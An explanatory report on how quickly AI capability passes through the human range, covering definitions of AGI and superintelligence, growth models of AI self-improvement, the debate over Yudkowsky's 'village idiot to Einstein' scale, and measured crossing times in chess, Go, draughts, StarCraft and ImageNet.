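# Whether AI capability passes gradually through the human range and can be reliably replicated at human-genius level

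## The three claims and what each one assumes

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with people. Some AI systems already beat every human at tasks such as chess, while others fail at things an ordinary adult does easily. Much forecasting concerns how long general-purpose AI will stay within the range of human ability, how far it will exceed the best people when it first passes them, and what a developer could do with a system that capable.

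Three claims about AI's progress through the human range are often made together. The *weak-start claim* is that early general AI systems may be less capable than an average person, which would leave time to study them before they become formidable. The *small-overshoot claim* is that the first superintelligence, meaning a system above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, may be only slightly more capable than a human genius. The *copying claim* is that a developer could reliably duplicate such a system and run as many copies as the hardware allows.

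None of the three claims follows from another. The statistician I. J. Good accepted something close to the copying claim but rejected the claim of a weak start. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1959 passage in which Good guesses that no mechanical brain will be really useful until it is near some critical size. He therefore expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones", with no long stage of mediocre machines in between.

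The reverse view is just as coherent. AI might improve from below-average to expert ability over decades, and the most capable system might still need an entire data centre for one instance, so nobody runs a second. Slow progress can also end in a large jump, if the last system below genius level takes over AI research and produces a successor far more capable than any human. Showing that a model can be copied perfectly is therefore no evidence about how gradually its makers reached that level of ability.

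### The human range and its upper end

The *human range* is the span of performance on a stated task or scale, from an untrained or average person to the best person on record. The *crossing time* is how long the best AI systems take to go from one stated point in that range to another stated point. When GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, appeared in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, the leading models had passed the experts. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review such cases in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* and put the usual crossing time from well below expert level to expert level at one to two years. That figure doesn't include the time from an ordinary expert to the best person alive. It also comes only from tasks where a crossing took place, which biases it towards short times.

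*Genius level* means performance equal to that of the best few living humans in a stated field. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, they would record what share of the sample the system outperforms. This works well around the median but not at genius level, because a sample of a thousand adults has only ten people above the 99th percentile and very probably nobody at genius level in any given field. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify. Testing whether a system has reached genius level in number theory therefore requires recruiting number theorists for the comparison.

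An AI system has an *uneven profile* (the literature often says "jagged") when it is above experts on some tasks and below ordinary people on others. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes present systems as adept at tasks that are very difficult for individual humans but prone to stumble on seemingly innocuous ones. Whether such a system is less capable than an average person depends on the list of tasks, so the weak-start claim has no definite content until someone specifies that list.

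### Competing bars for AGI and superintelligence

How much the claims assert also depends on where one sets two thresholds. The lower one is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, place it at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and this report uses that meaning unless it gives another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such adults. Shah and colleagues plan for a more demanding level, "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other definitions in use, including one of a different kind, a system that can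 automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. A system could meet that definition while remaining below average at other tasks, such as judging the mood of a tense meeting.

The weak-start claim nearly contradicts itself on the median bar, because a system that is below the median person on most tasks is not yet an AGI. The claim needs a lower bar, or it has to concern the tasks on which an AGI still lags. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a five-level scale from Google DeepMind whose bottom grade, "Emerging", requires a system to match unskilled humans. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini available at the time were placed in that grade because they covered many domains but stayed below the median skilled person in most. By that standard, the weak start has already happened. Genewein and colleagues add that the first system to reach their median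 bar will already be superhuman on many tasks, so its abilities will not be uniformly average.

The thresholds for superintelligence differ much more, mainly in whether they compare a system with one person or with an organisation. "Superhuman", the top of the five-level scale, means outperforming 100% of skilled humans individually. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their ASI reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. They think a system that only matches experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, is arguably also a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI.

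AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as one that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An ASI must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on some scale and the best human scores 150, the first threshold is 150 and the second is 250. A system at 155, slightly above genius, passes the first but is 95 points short of the second. It also fails to meet the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence, cited in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains".

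The claim that "the first superintelligence may be only slightly more capable than a human genius" is a substantive prediction under a one-person bar and a contradiction under the bar set by Genewein and colleagues. Two people using different bars can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about the claim. But Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so a group of slightly-above-genius systems might meet their bar together even if one of them could not. This would not change the size of the first step past the best human.

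### Why the human reference point moves

People with textbooks, computers and colleagues can do more than people without them, so Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target. They note that humans could in principle even match any ASI on any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. They rule this out by stipulating that the humans have only 2010 technology.

The same problem occurs in ordinary tests. Margondai and colleagues discuss a preprint in which an AI system from Microsoft-affiliated authors reached 80 to 85.5% accuracy on 304 difficult diagnostic cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues. With either, they would presumably have scored higher, narrowing the AI's lead by an unknown amount. Burnell and colleagues ask that human participants at least get the same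 tools as the AI system. Even then, tools can change what a test measures. A history quiz taken with internet access tests searching instead of memory. They also compare the software built around a model to a calculator used by a person. Both can raise the score, but whether they raise intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined.

Some researchers would stop measuring AI against humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) holds that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, and that AI progress need not follow the human pattern. Specifying the task, the group of people and the tools answers most of the first objection. The second is more serious for the weak-start and small-overshoot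 claims, because both assume that "average person" and "genius" are useful markers of AI progress. It doesn't affect the copying claim, because how well a system can be copied doesn't depend on whom it resembles.

### Three senses of "gradual"

In its plainest sense, "gradually" refers to *calendar time*. The weak-start claim depends on this sense, because a below-average stage that lasted one weekend would leave no time to study anything.

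Progress can also be gradual relative to *research effort*, or to the inputs to AI more broadly. Shah and colleagues base their safety plan on this sense. Their "approximate continuity" assumption is that general capabilities scale fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. They don't assume that progress is gradual over calendar time. If AI systems take over machine-learning research, the supply of research labour surges, and capability could jump from one month to the next while still following the earlier trend relative to research effort.

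Their evidence is reasonably good for broad scores and weaker for single tasks. Owen's 2024 analysis, which they cite, predicted aggregate benchmark results to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step, and those steps involved about ten times more training computation. But 20 points is a wide margin compared with the human range. When GPQA launched, the best model trailed the experts by 26 points. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about twenty months. Progress could satisfy the continuity assumption and still take models through most of the human range in a single generation. This is more likely if the human range is narrow, as claimed in the well-known argument that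 the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds.

Finally, progress can be gradual *within one training run*. A model starts training with random settings and can do nothing useful, so if it ends above genius level on some task, it may well have passed through average and expert performance during training. The evidence that Shah and colleagues collect doesn't test this, because it compares finished models of different sizes. A developer who tests only finished models could see a below-average system followed by a superhuman one, even if the second passed through the human range during training. Testing versions saved during that intermediate stage would reveal it.

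### What each claim needs

| Claim | What has to hold | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak start | A common scale or a stated set of tasks; progress slow enough for people to see the below-average stage | General systems go from negligible ability to above-average ability before anyone can examine the stage between |
| Small overshoot | Small steps between successive systems; no fast feedback from AI into AI research | The first system past the best humans comes at the end of a large step |
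| Copying | The ability lies in state that a computer can copy; enough hardware; little variation between runs | The ability depends on something outside the copied state, hardware is too scarce, or the system performs at its best only now and then |

Shah and colleagues express the condition about feedback with a standard growth model, in which the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at the rate θ · A^(−β) · I^λ. Here I is the research input, θ is a constant, β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ expresses how much extra input helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock c of computing hardware, then I = cA and the growth rate becomes θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β). Every improvement then speeds up the next one if λ is larger than β, and progress slows down if λ is smaller.

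Estimates of the ratio λ/β fall on both sides of the critical value of 1. Erdil and colleagues, on whom Shah and colleagues rely, obtained 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Ignoring the computing power that experiments use biases the model's growth estimates upward, while holding hardware fixed biases them downward.

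Newer calculations don't settle whether AI self-improvement would sustain itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes AI taking on a larger share of research tasks from AI doing its existing tasks with less computation. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to happen fast enough, and it occurred in 49% of his simulations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by about 15% for self-improvement to sustain itself. Its rough calculation from the last two years of progress puts the actual effect below that. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, outcomes range from reaching ASI within months of fully automating AI research to progress fizzling out unless computing power increases.

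Even fast feedback alone would not refute the small-overshoot claim. The overshoot depends on the capability gap between one system and the next, and developers would keep that gap small if they trained and tested new systems proportionately more often. The claim is at risk if progress speeds up more than testing does.

For the copying claim, a *copy* is a running instance of a model with the same trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Copies may differ in their memory and instructions. Genewein and colleagues list lossless copying of both program and memory among the basic advantages of digital systems. *Re-creation* means training a second model to the same level, which is more expensive and unnecessary for a developer who holds the weights. Identical weights do not guarantee identical work. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce "wildly different results"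 when it repeats a task, especially a complex task with many steps. If a model reaches genius level on one attempt in five, a thousand copies making one attempt each would produce about two hundred successes, and someone would still have to identify them.

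## The argument over how wide the human range is

The best-known case for a narrow human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he contrasts two drawings of the scale of intelligence. The everyday version runs from the "village idiot" at the left end to Einstein at the right end. In his own version a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, the last two side by side, and the line runs on far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the same picture, and many readers took a forecast about AI from it. Written out in full, the forecast has four steps:

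1. All human brains share nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences.
2. On the scale of possible minds, the distance between the two men is therefore tiny compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to the village idiot.
3. The time that developers need to move AI along a stretch of this scale is roughly proportional to the length of the stretch.
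4. AI will therefore take a long time to reach the village idiot and very little time to go on to Einstein.

Yudkowsky's essay contains only steps 1 and 2, which are about the scale, and gives no dates or speeds. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) drew out the claim about speed with an example. If AI reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

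Even if Yudkowsky's scale is right, the forecast could still be wrong, because a short stretch of the scale may be the hardest to cover. A sprinter can need more training to cut the last tenth of a second from their time than to cut the whole second before it.

Much of the essay is about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's. When Yudkowsky showed his drawing at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky would put a computer the size of a planet there, though he admits that examples from science fiction are not evidence. His better argument is that human brains evolved for hunting and for quarrelling over the meat, so physics is a very odd use for them. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 insights a month, but nobody has nearly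 that many. This makes minds far above Einstein plausible, but it has no bearing on how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

### A separate argument for speed

Yudkowsky has an argument for fast progress that doesn't depend on a narrow human range. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and compares this with a nuclear reactor. The key number in a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly largely because a small share of neutrons emerge with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

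For AI, the counterpart of k is the return on reinvested improvements, which plays much the same role as the ratio λ/β in the growth model described earlier. If an amount of thinking w improves the system only by log(w), reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), which is barely more, so progress levels off. Yudkowsky's case for high returns rests partly on human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". AI could cross even a wide human range quickly if returns are high, or take a long time to cross a narrow one if they are low.

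### Distance in design and distance in achievement

Soon after the 2008 essay appeared, a reader pointed out that the drawing could show either how much design work a mind requires or how much the mind can accomplish. Evolution took far longer to produce humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees than to produce the differences among people, so the human range is clearly small if the drawing shows design work, but less obviously so if it shows what a mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but doubted they would diverge as much as his critics thought.

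A commenter called bob unwin9 proposed that the width of the human range depends on the ability being compared. Nearly everyone learns a language without lessons, understands other people's desires and beliefs, and picks up the local customs. People differ much more in deliberate reasoning, where his impression is that a gifted thinker may do more good work in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime. The distinction matters for AI because the village idiot would be next to Einstein on a scale based on shared abilities, but next to the chimpanzee on one based on physics papers.

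Yudkowsky answered that achievements exaggerate differences between minds. He imagined a virus that kills enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed fast-food restaurants in the old world. On this view, part of Einstein's lead comes from a society that sends its strongest students into physics. But the thought experiment doesn't show that the new physicists would have found general relativity, which is the sort of achievement people have in mind when they ask about genius-level AI.

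### The evidence for a wide range

*The range of human intelligence*, a reply to Yudkowsky by the research project AI Impacts, collects measurements of performance. It reports that a third of the entrants in one Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, scored zero, while someone scored 100. Shockley's 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers supposedly differ by a similar factor, though this is disputed. All these people were good enough to enter their fields, so the gap between an average adult and the best should be wider still.

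These figures show large differences in results, but they don't directly measure differences in mental ability. The Putnam problems are very hard, and the same two students might have scored 60 and 100 on an easier exam. Small advantages in skill can also produce large differences in output. Suppose a research result requires eight skills, and the best researcher is one third better at each. If the advantages multiply, that researcher's output is (4/3)^8, or about ten, times as large. AI Impacts itself notes that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of the differences.

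Measurements on scales with a true zero often give a narrower range. In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on such scales, including for physical abilities such as running, and found that the best were often only two to three times as good. AI Impacts' figures for runners are similar, with the fastest people about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

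An experiment from the 1960s tested how quickly people and other primates learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The best humans needed 622 fewer trials than the children, who needed 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the two gaps look about equal in absolute terms. In relative terms, the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. By either measure, the human range on this task is far from tiny. But this is a single old study, and its slowest humans were young children.

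AI Impacts' strongest evidence on speed is the history of AI. Programs took about forty years to cross most of the human range in chess and about twenty-five in Go. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beyond the best, and AI Impacts guesses that the full crossing would have taken at least a decade. Unlike the test scores, these records measure how long developers need, which is the subject of step 3 of the argument. Most come from board games, as AI Impacts admits, and all come from narrow systems.

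### Why harmful mutations make the range uninformative

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes a different step in the argument. She accepts that all human brains are very similar but denies that this makes it easy to get from one level of intelligence to the next. She suggests that the smartest people may be better instances of the same design.

Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some reach hundreds of miles per hour, while others barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. An afternoon of repairs would fix a broken one, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Someone building a first car from scratch might look at the yard and wrongly conclude that any car that reaches two miles per hour will soon be racing. The home-made car lacks the rocket cars' design, and supplying it could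 take two centuries.

Genetics gives a reason to expect many "broken" instances among people. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. In the simplest textbook model, a harmful variant that arises at rate u and reduces reproductive success by a fraction s settles at a frequency of about u/s. If a variant arises once in 100,000 births and reduces reproductive success by 1%, about one person in a thousand carries it. Thousands of such variants affecting the brain would produce a broad spread of intelligence. Neither u nor s depends on how hard it is to engineer a better brain, so the spread would be the same whether that was easy or nearly impossible.

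Grace adds that the spread of human ability would be informative about AI progress if the harm from one mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing one small improvement. She says that a better understanding of what causes the variation could support stronger conclusions. Her argument also implies that a wide spread is no evidence that AI will progress slowly, since the spread would look the same whether progress were fast or slow. The case against a quick crossing therefore rests mostly on the crossing times in actual AI projects.

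One reader asked why computers couldn't quickly become better instances of a design that already exists. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best that anyone has built, and that it would be strange to have a good design and only broken, easily repaired examples of it. This reply has weakened since 2015. Developers of language models have often gained a lot by training a larger version of nearly the same design on more data. The larger version costs far more, so this isn't an easy repair, but it shows that a design can have much better instances than the ones its makers built first.

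### Alexander's change of mind

Alexander originally found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and cited a Go program's sudden victory over a world champion to support it. He changed his mind about the historical record after seeing Grace's data, which showed that AI had taken decades to cross the human range in field after field. He then tried to explain why the human range is so wide for machines when human brains are so alike.

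Harmful mutations explain why people differ from one another, but he still thought a mouse must be much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein. If so, programs should have spent most of their time below the human range.

He also considered whether people are bad at chess because the brain isn't built for it. Someone whose powerful computer ran only *Minecraft* would have to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, and the calculator would be slow. A poor chess player might likewise be using only a small part of the brain's power, while a master has learned to use much more. On this view, the human range is wide only in unnatural tasks. Alexander objected that driving relies on vision and movement, which brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars seemed to him at the time to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

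The cars suggested another explanation. They had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they handled ice and animals on the road badly. A machine with such uneven abilities can have an average inside the human range without being humanlike at anything. Alexander was surprised that the average fell there so often. A commenter suggested that people stage contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so they don't hold races to add up a spreadsheet. If this is right, part of the long crossing time comes from the choice of tasks, and the same bias affects AI Impacts' list of games.

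Alexander thought an enormous human range fitted the data best. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project takes five years to reach 20 and continues at the same pace, it needs 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Harmful mutations could then explain the wide range, because a species so far above the others leaves a lot of room for damaged versions that are still cleverer than a chimpanzee.

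The physical evidence Alexander gathered for this is thin. The encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size adjusted for body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. It increases fivefold from mouse to chimpanzee and threefold from chimpanzee to human, but the second increase is larger in absolute terms (5 against 2). In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a gap of 450. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was at least 550 larger. Alexander treats brain size as a very weak proxy for intelligence, and he ends the essay unsure.

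Even if the human range is as enormous as he suggests, progress through it would not necessarily be slow. If evolution lifted humans so far above chimpanzees in a short time, then intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. So AI could take decades to cross the human range if progress is linear, or very little time if adding resources is enough.

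### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the main lesson of recent years was that the chart with the tiny gap was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism, but said he had won a clear bet, evidently the one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. He put the distance at less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey and said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

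Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which puts the start at about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. If the start was GPT-4o or o1 instead, the crossing had lasted only about a year when he wrote. He also didn't claim that AI had reached Einstein's level, so his figure is the time since an uncertain starting point rather than the time a full crossing takes.

As a share of calendar time, 7% is still much closer to his drawing than to Alexander's zoological scale, where the stretch from the village idiot to Einstein takes up three quarters of the length. But measuring by calendar time makes the drawing look more accurate than it is, because developers put far more into the last five years than into any earlier five. At the fourfold yearly growth in training computation that Genewein and colleagues report, the largest training run becomes about a thousand times larger in five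 years. With that much growth, AI could cross even a wide human range in a short time.

In the forum discussion that followed, a former MIRI employee called the chart the most obvious example of how Yudkowsky's circle had been wrong about AI. Another participant asked what the evidence was, since the 2008 essay had been about the vast space above Einstein, and recent AI had done nothing to shrink that. The critic conceded the point and apologised for a sloppy reading. Yudkowsky told him not to take anything back. He admitted having been wrong about how long AI would need to get from apparently being a village idiot to apparently being Einstein, but did not withdraw his claim about the scale.

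How large Yudkowsky's error was depends on what he had predicted. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had defined a "fast" rise in capability as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By that definition, a five-year rise is not fast. Several participants recalled that people around MIRI had expected AI to go from nearly useless to overwhelming within months at most. Others replied that these forecasts concerned an AI that improves itself, whereas the models of 2020 to 2025 had improved mainly through the work of human researchers. That is a fair defence of the self-improvement forecast, but not of the argument that AI would cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar, since that argument included nothing about who would do the research.

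A rough calculation shows how far off that inference was. Another forum user suggested treating GPT-2, from 2019, as about the level of a chimpanzee and GPT-4, from 2023, as already above the village idiot. If the distance from there to Einstein were a quarter of what those four years covered, and progress kept its pace, an Einstein-level model should have appeared in 2024, and none did. Defenders of the chart can reject the labels, because GPT-4 knew more than any village idiot but could not hold down an ordinary job unsupervised. But then nobody can use the same models to support the chart.

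### Imitation and knowledge as explanations

Two explanations from the discussion are meant to reconcile Yudkowsky's scale with the slow crossing. One concerns the training data. Developers first train a language model to predict text written by people, which takes it from random settings to roughly human performance in a single run. To go further, they need examples of better thinking. The internet is full of text by ordinary people, but no large body of text records how the best people think. Progress would then be very fast up to the level of the typical author and slow after that, even if the distance from there to genius is short.

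An opponent replied that the measurements show no such slowdown, because the length of tasks that models can complete had grown steadily, and somewhat faster after GPT-4 than before it. The defender of the imitation account answered that this compares one finished model with the next, while his point was about the rise within a single training run, which needs only computation. Both observations can be true, since they concern two of the senses of "gradual" set out earlier. But the reply weakens his explanation. One would expect any method that starts at zero to produce a fast rise in the first run and then steady gains from model to model, so this pattern doesn't show that human text holds the later models back.

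The older evidence poses a second problem for the imitation account. The chess programs of the 1970s and 1980s searched through possible moves rather than learning from human writing, yet they still took decades to go from beginner to champion. So imitation can explain at most the case of language models. Defenders of the account still expect a quick crossing once somebody builds a truly general AI on different principles. This prediction needs a stated test for "truly general", because otherwise any AI that crosses slowly can be dismissed as the wrong kind.

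The other explanation is that performance depends on both reasoning ability and knowledge, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose a test score equals knowledge plus three times reasoning. A person with 35 points of reasoning and 15 of knowledge scores 120. A model with 20 points of reasoning and 60 of knowledge also scores 120. To gain 30 points, the model needs 10 more points of reasoning or 30 more of knowledge. If developers mostly add knowledge, the model moves slowly through the human range, even though a small improvement in reasoning would take a person from mediocre to brilliant.

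The main evidence for this view is that people learn from far fewer examples than programs do. A person improves much more at chess or Go from a thousand games than a program does. One participant objected that developers had never tried hard to reduce the number of games, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. He also estimated that game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are in turn ten to a hundred times smaller than the human brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of learning method from the effect of size.

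He also raised a more fundamental objection, that much of human intelligence may consist of learned methods, in which case there is no separate quantity of reasoning for knowledge to replace. In experiments with young children and apes, children stand out less for general problem-solving than for how readily they copy others, and outstanding scientists often hold foolish opinions outside their own field. The knowledge account's proposer granted that this objection might be right. That account is useful only if someone can measure reasoning apart from knowledge.

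Chess again offers a partial check, because the early programs knew little about the game and made up for poor judgement by calculating enormous numbers of moves. That contradicts the narrow knowledge account but fits a broader version, in which machines compensate for a weakness with whatever they have in abundance. The broader version covers both chess programs and language models, which the imitation account can't, but it is also easier to stretch to fit any result.

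The two accounts differ on where progress should slow down. If imitation is the cause, gains per unit of computation should drop when a model passes the level of the people who wrote its training text. The drop should be small or absent in fields such as programming, where a computer can check answers and the model can learn from its own successes. If knowledge is compensating for weak reasoning, there is no reason to expect a drop at that level. The steady growth in task length is therefore evidence against imitation, but only weak evidence, because developers also train models on checkable tasks like those in the tests.

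Learning speed on unfamiliar material would be a better test of the knowledge account. Researchers could invent a game, choose people and models with equal scores on familiar problems, and count how many examples each needs to play well. Every model would have to receive the examples in the same way, because learning from examples in a prompt differs from learning through training that changes the model's weights. If the knowledge account is right, the models should need many more examples than the people, and this gap should persist in later models even as their scores on familiar problems rise. The imitation account does not require such a gap. If each new generation of models needed fewer examples until it matched the quickest human learners, the claim that knowledge compensates for weak reasoning would lose its main support.

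## How long AI took to cross the human range in chess, Go and image recognition

Chess and Go have the best records of how long AI took to cross the human range, because researchers can rate people and programs in the same way. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adds a task without an opponent. AI Impacts has dated the crossing in all three, usually with better evidence for its end than for its beginning.

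### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the usual rating system so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero, so equally rated players can expect 0.5 points each per game. For a player rated 100 points above the world champion, the exponent is −0.25 and E is 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. For a player 700 points above the champion, the exponent is −1.75 and E is about 98%. The International Chess Federation's regulations (FIDE, 2023) use a slightly different table, which gives 99% for a 700-point gap.

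For a given game, the rating formula makes "slightly more capable than a human genius" measurable. On average, the human champion would score more than a third of the available points against an opponent rated 100 points higher, but would need nearly sixty games to score a single point against one rated 700 points higher.

A rating measures a player's strength relative to a particular group of players and means little outside that group. Programs mostly play other programs, so a chess program rated 3,000 on a computer list and a person rated 2,800 on FIDE's list may never have had an opponent in common. The 200-point gap is therefore a rough estimate of the difference in their strength.

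### Crossing times and their weak points

Human chess ratings range from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs entered this range by 1957, when the first complete chess program played at around 800. They passed the top of it about 49 years later, in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't treat that as the end of the crossing because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

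The starting point is the less certain of the two. The rating of 800 comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to name a source, and another diagram puts a machine above 1,000 around 1950. But an error of seven years would make little difference to a crossing that took half a century.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could only estimate the latest date by which Go programs had entered the human range, because early programs didn't play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, nineteen years after the first one. Grace puts the end of the crossing in 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. In October, DeepMind announced a version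 that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points. The October version would therefore have been at least Ke Jie's equal even if the May version had been 360 points weaker than him and had won by luck. These dates imply that the crossing took more than 30 years.

AI crossed the human range much faster on ImageNet. A person or program names five categories for each photograph and gets credit if the right one is among them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) dates the crossing from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, to 2015, when a later network reached 4.5%. The human error rate was 19% without training and 5.1% with it.

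Those two human levels are based on six people. The untrained level is the median score of five AI Impacts staff and friends, who got between 74% and 89% right with no time limit. The trained level is the score of a single annotator who first practised on a few hundred images. Hardly anybody does this task for fun, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice. The annotator classified 1,500 images, so chance alone makes the measured error rate uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points, which is as large as the 2015 network's lead over the annotator.

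Two other games suggest that AI normally takes decades to cross the human range in a game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years, from 1956 to 1994. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years for a video game in which players command armies in real time. The StarCraft dates are hard to interpret, because the first computer opponent, in 1998, had information that human players lacked. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in 2018, but many observers complained that it won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right.

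### How the choice of interval changes the verdict

Whether a crossing looks slow depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

| Interval | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: beginner to above the highest human rating | 1957–2006 | 49 years |
| Chess: beginner to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov | 1957–1997 | 40 years |
| Go: beginner to best human | before 1987–2017 | over 30 years |
| Go: first win over a professional to the win over Lee Sedol | October 2015–March 2016 | 5 months |
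| Go: random moves to superhuman play in one training run | 2017 | under 3 days |
| ImageNet: untrained to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 years |

In October 2015, AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Five months later, it beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, by four games to one (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo*). Programs took decades to get from beginner to champion, but only five months passed between the first win over a professional and the win over a world-class player.

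Chess programs probably didn't pass through the top of the range this quickly. On the usual scale, an average player has 1,500 points and a professional 2,200. If programs gained points at a constant pace between 1957 and 2006, they needed about sixteen years to get from beginner to average player, another sixteen to reach professional level, and sixteen more to pass Carlsen's record rating.

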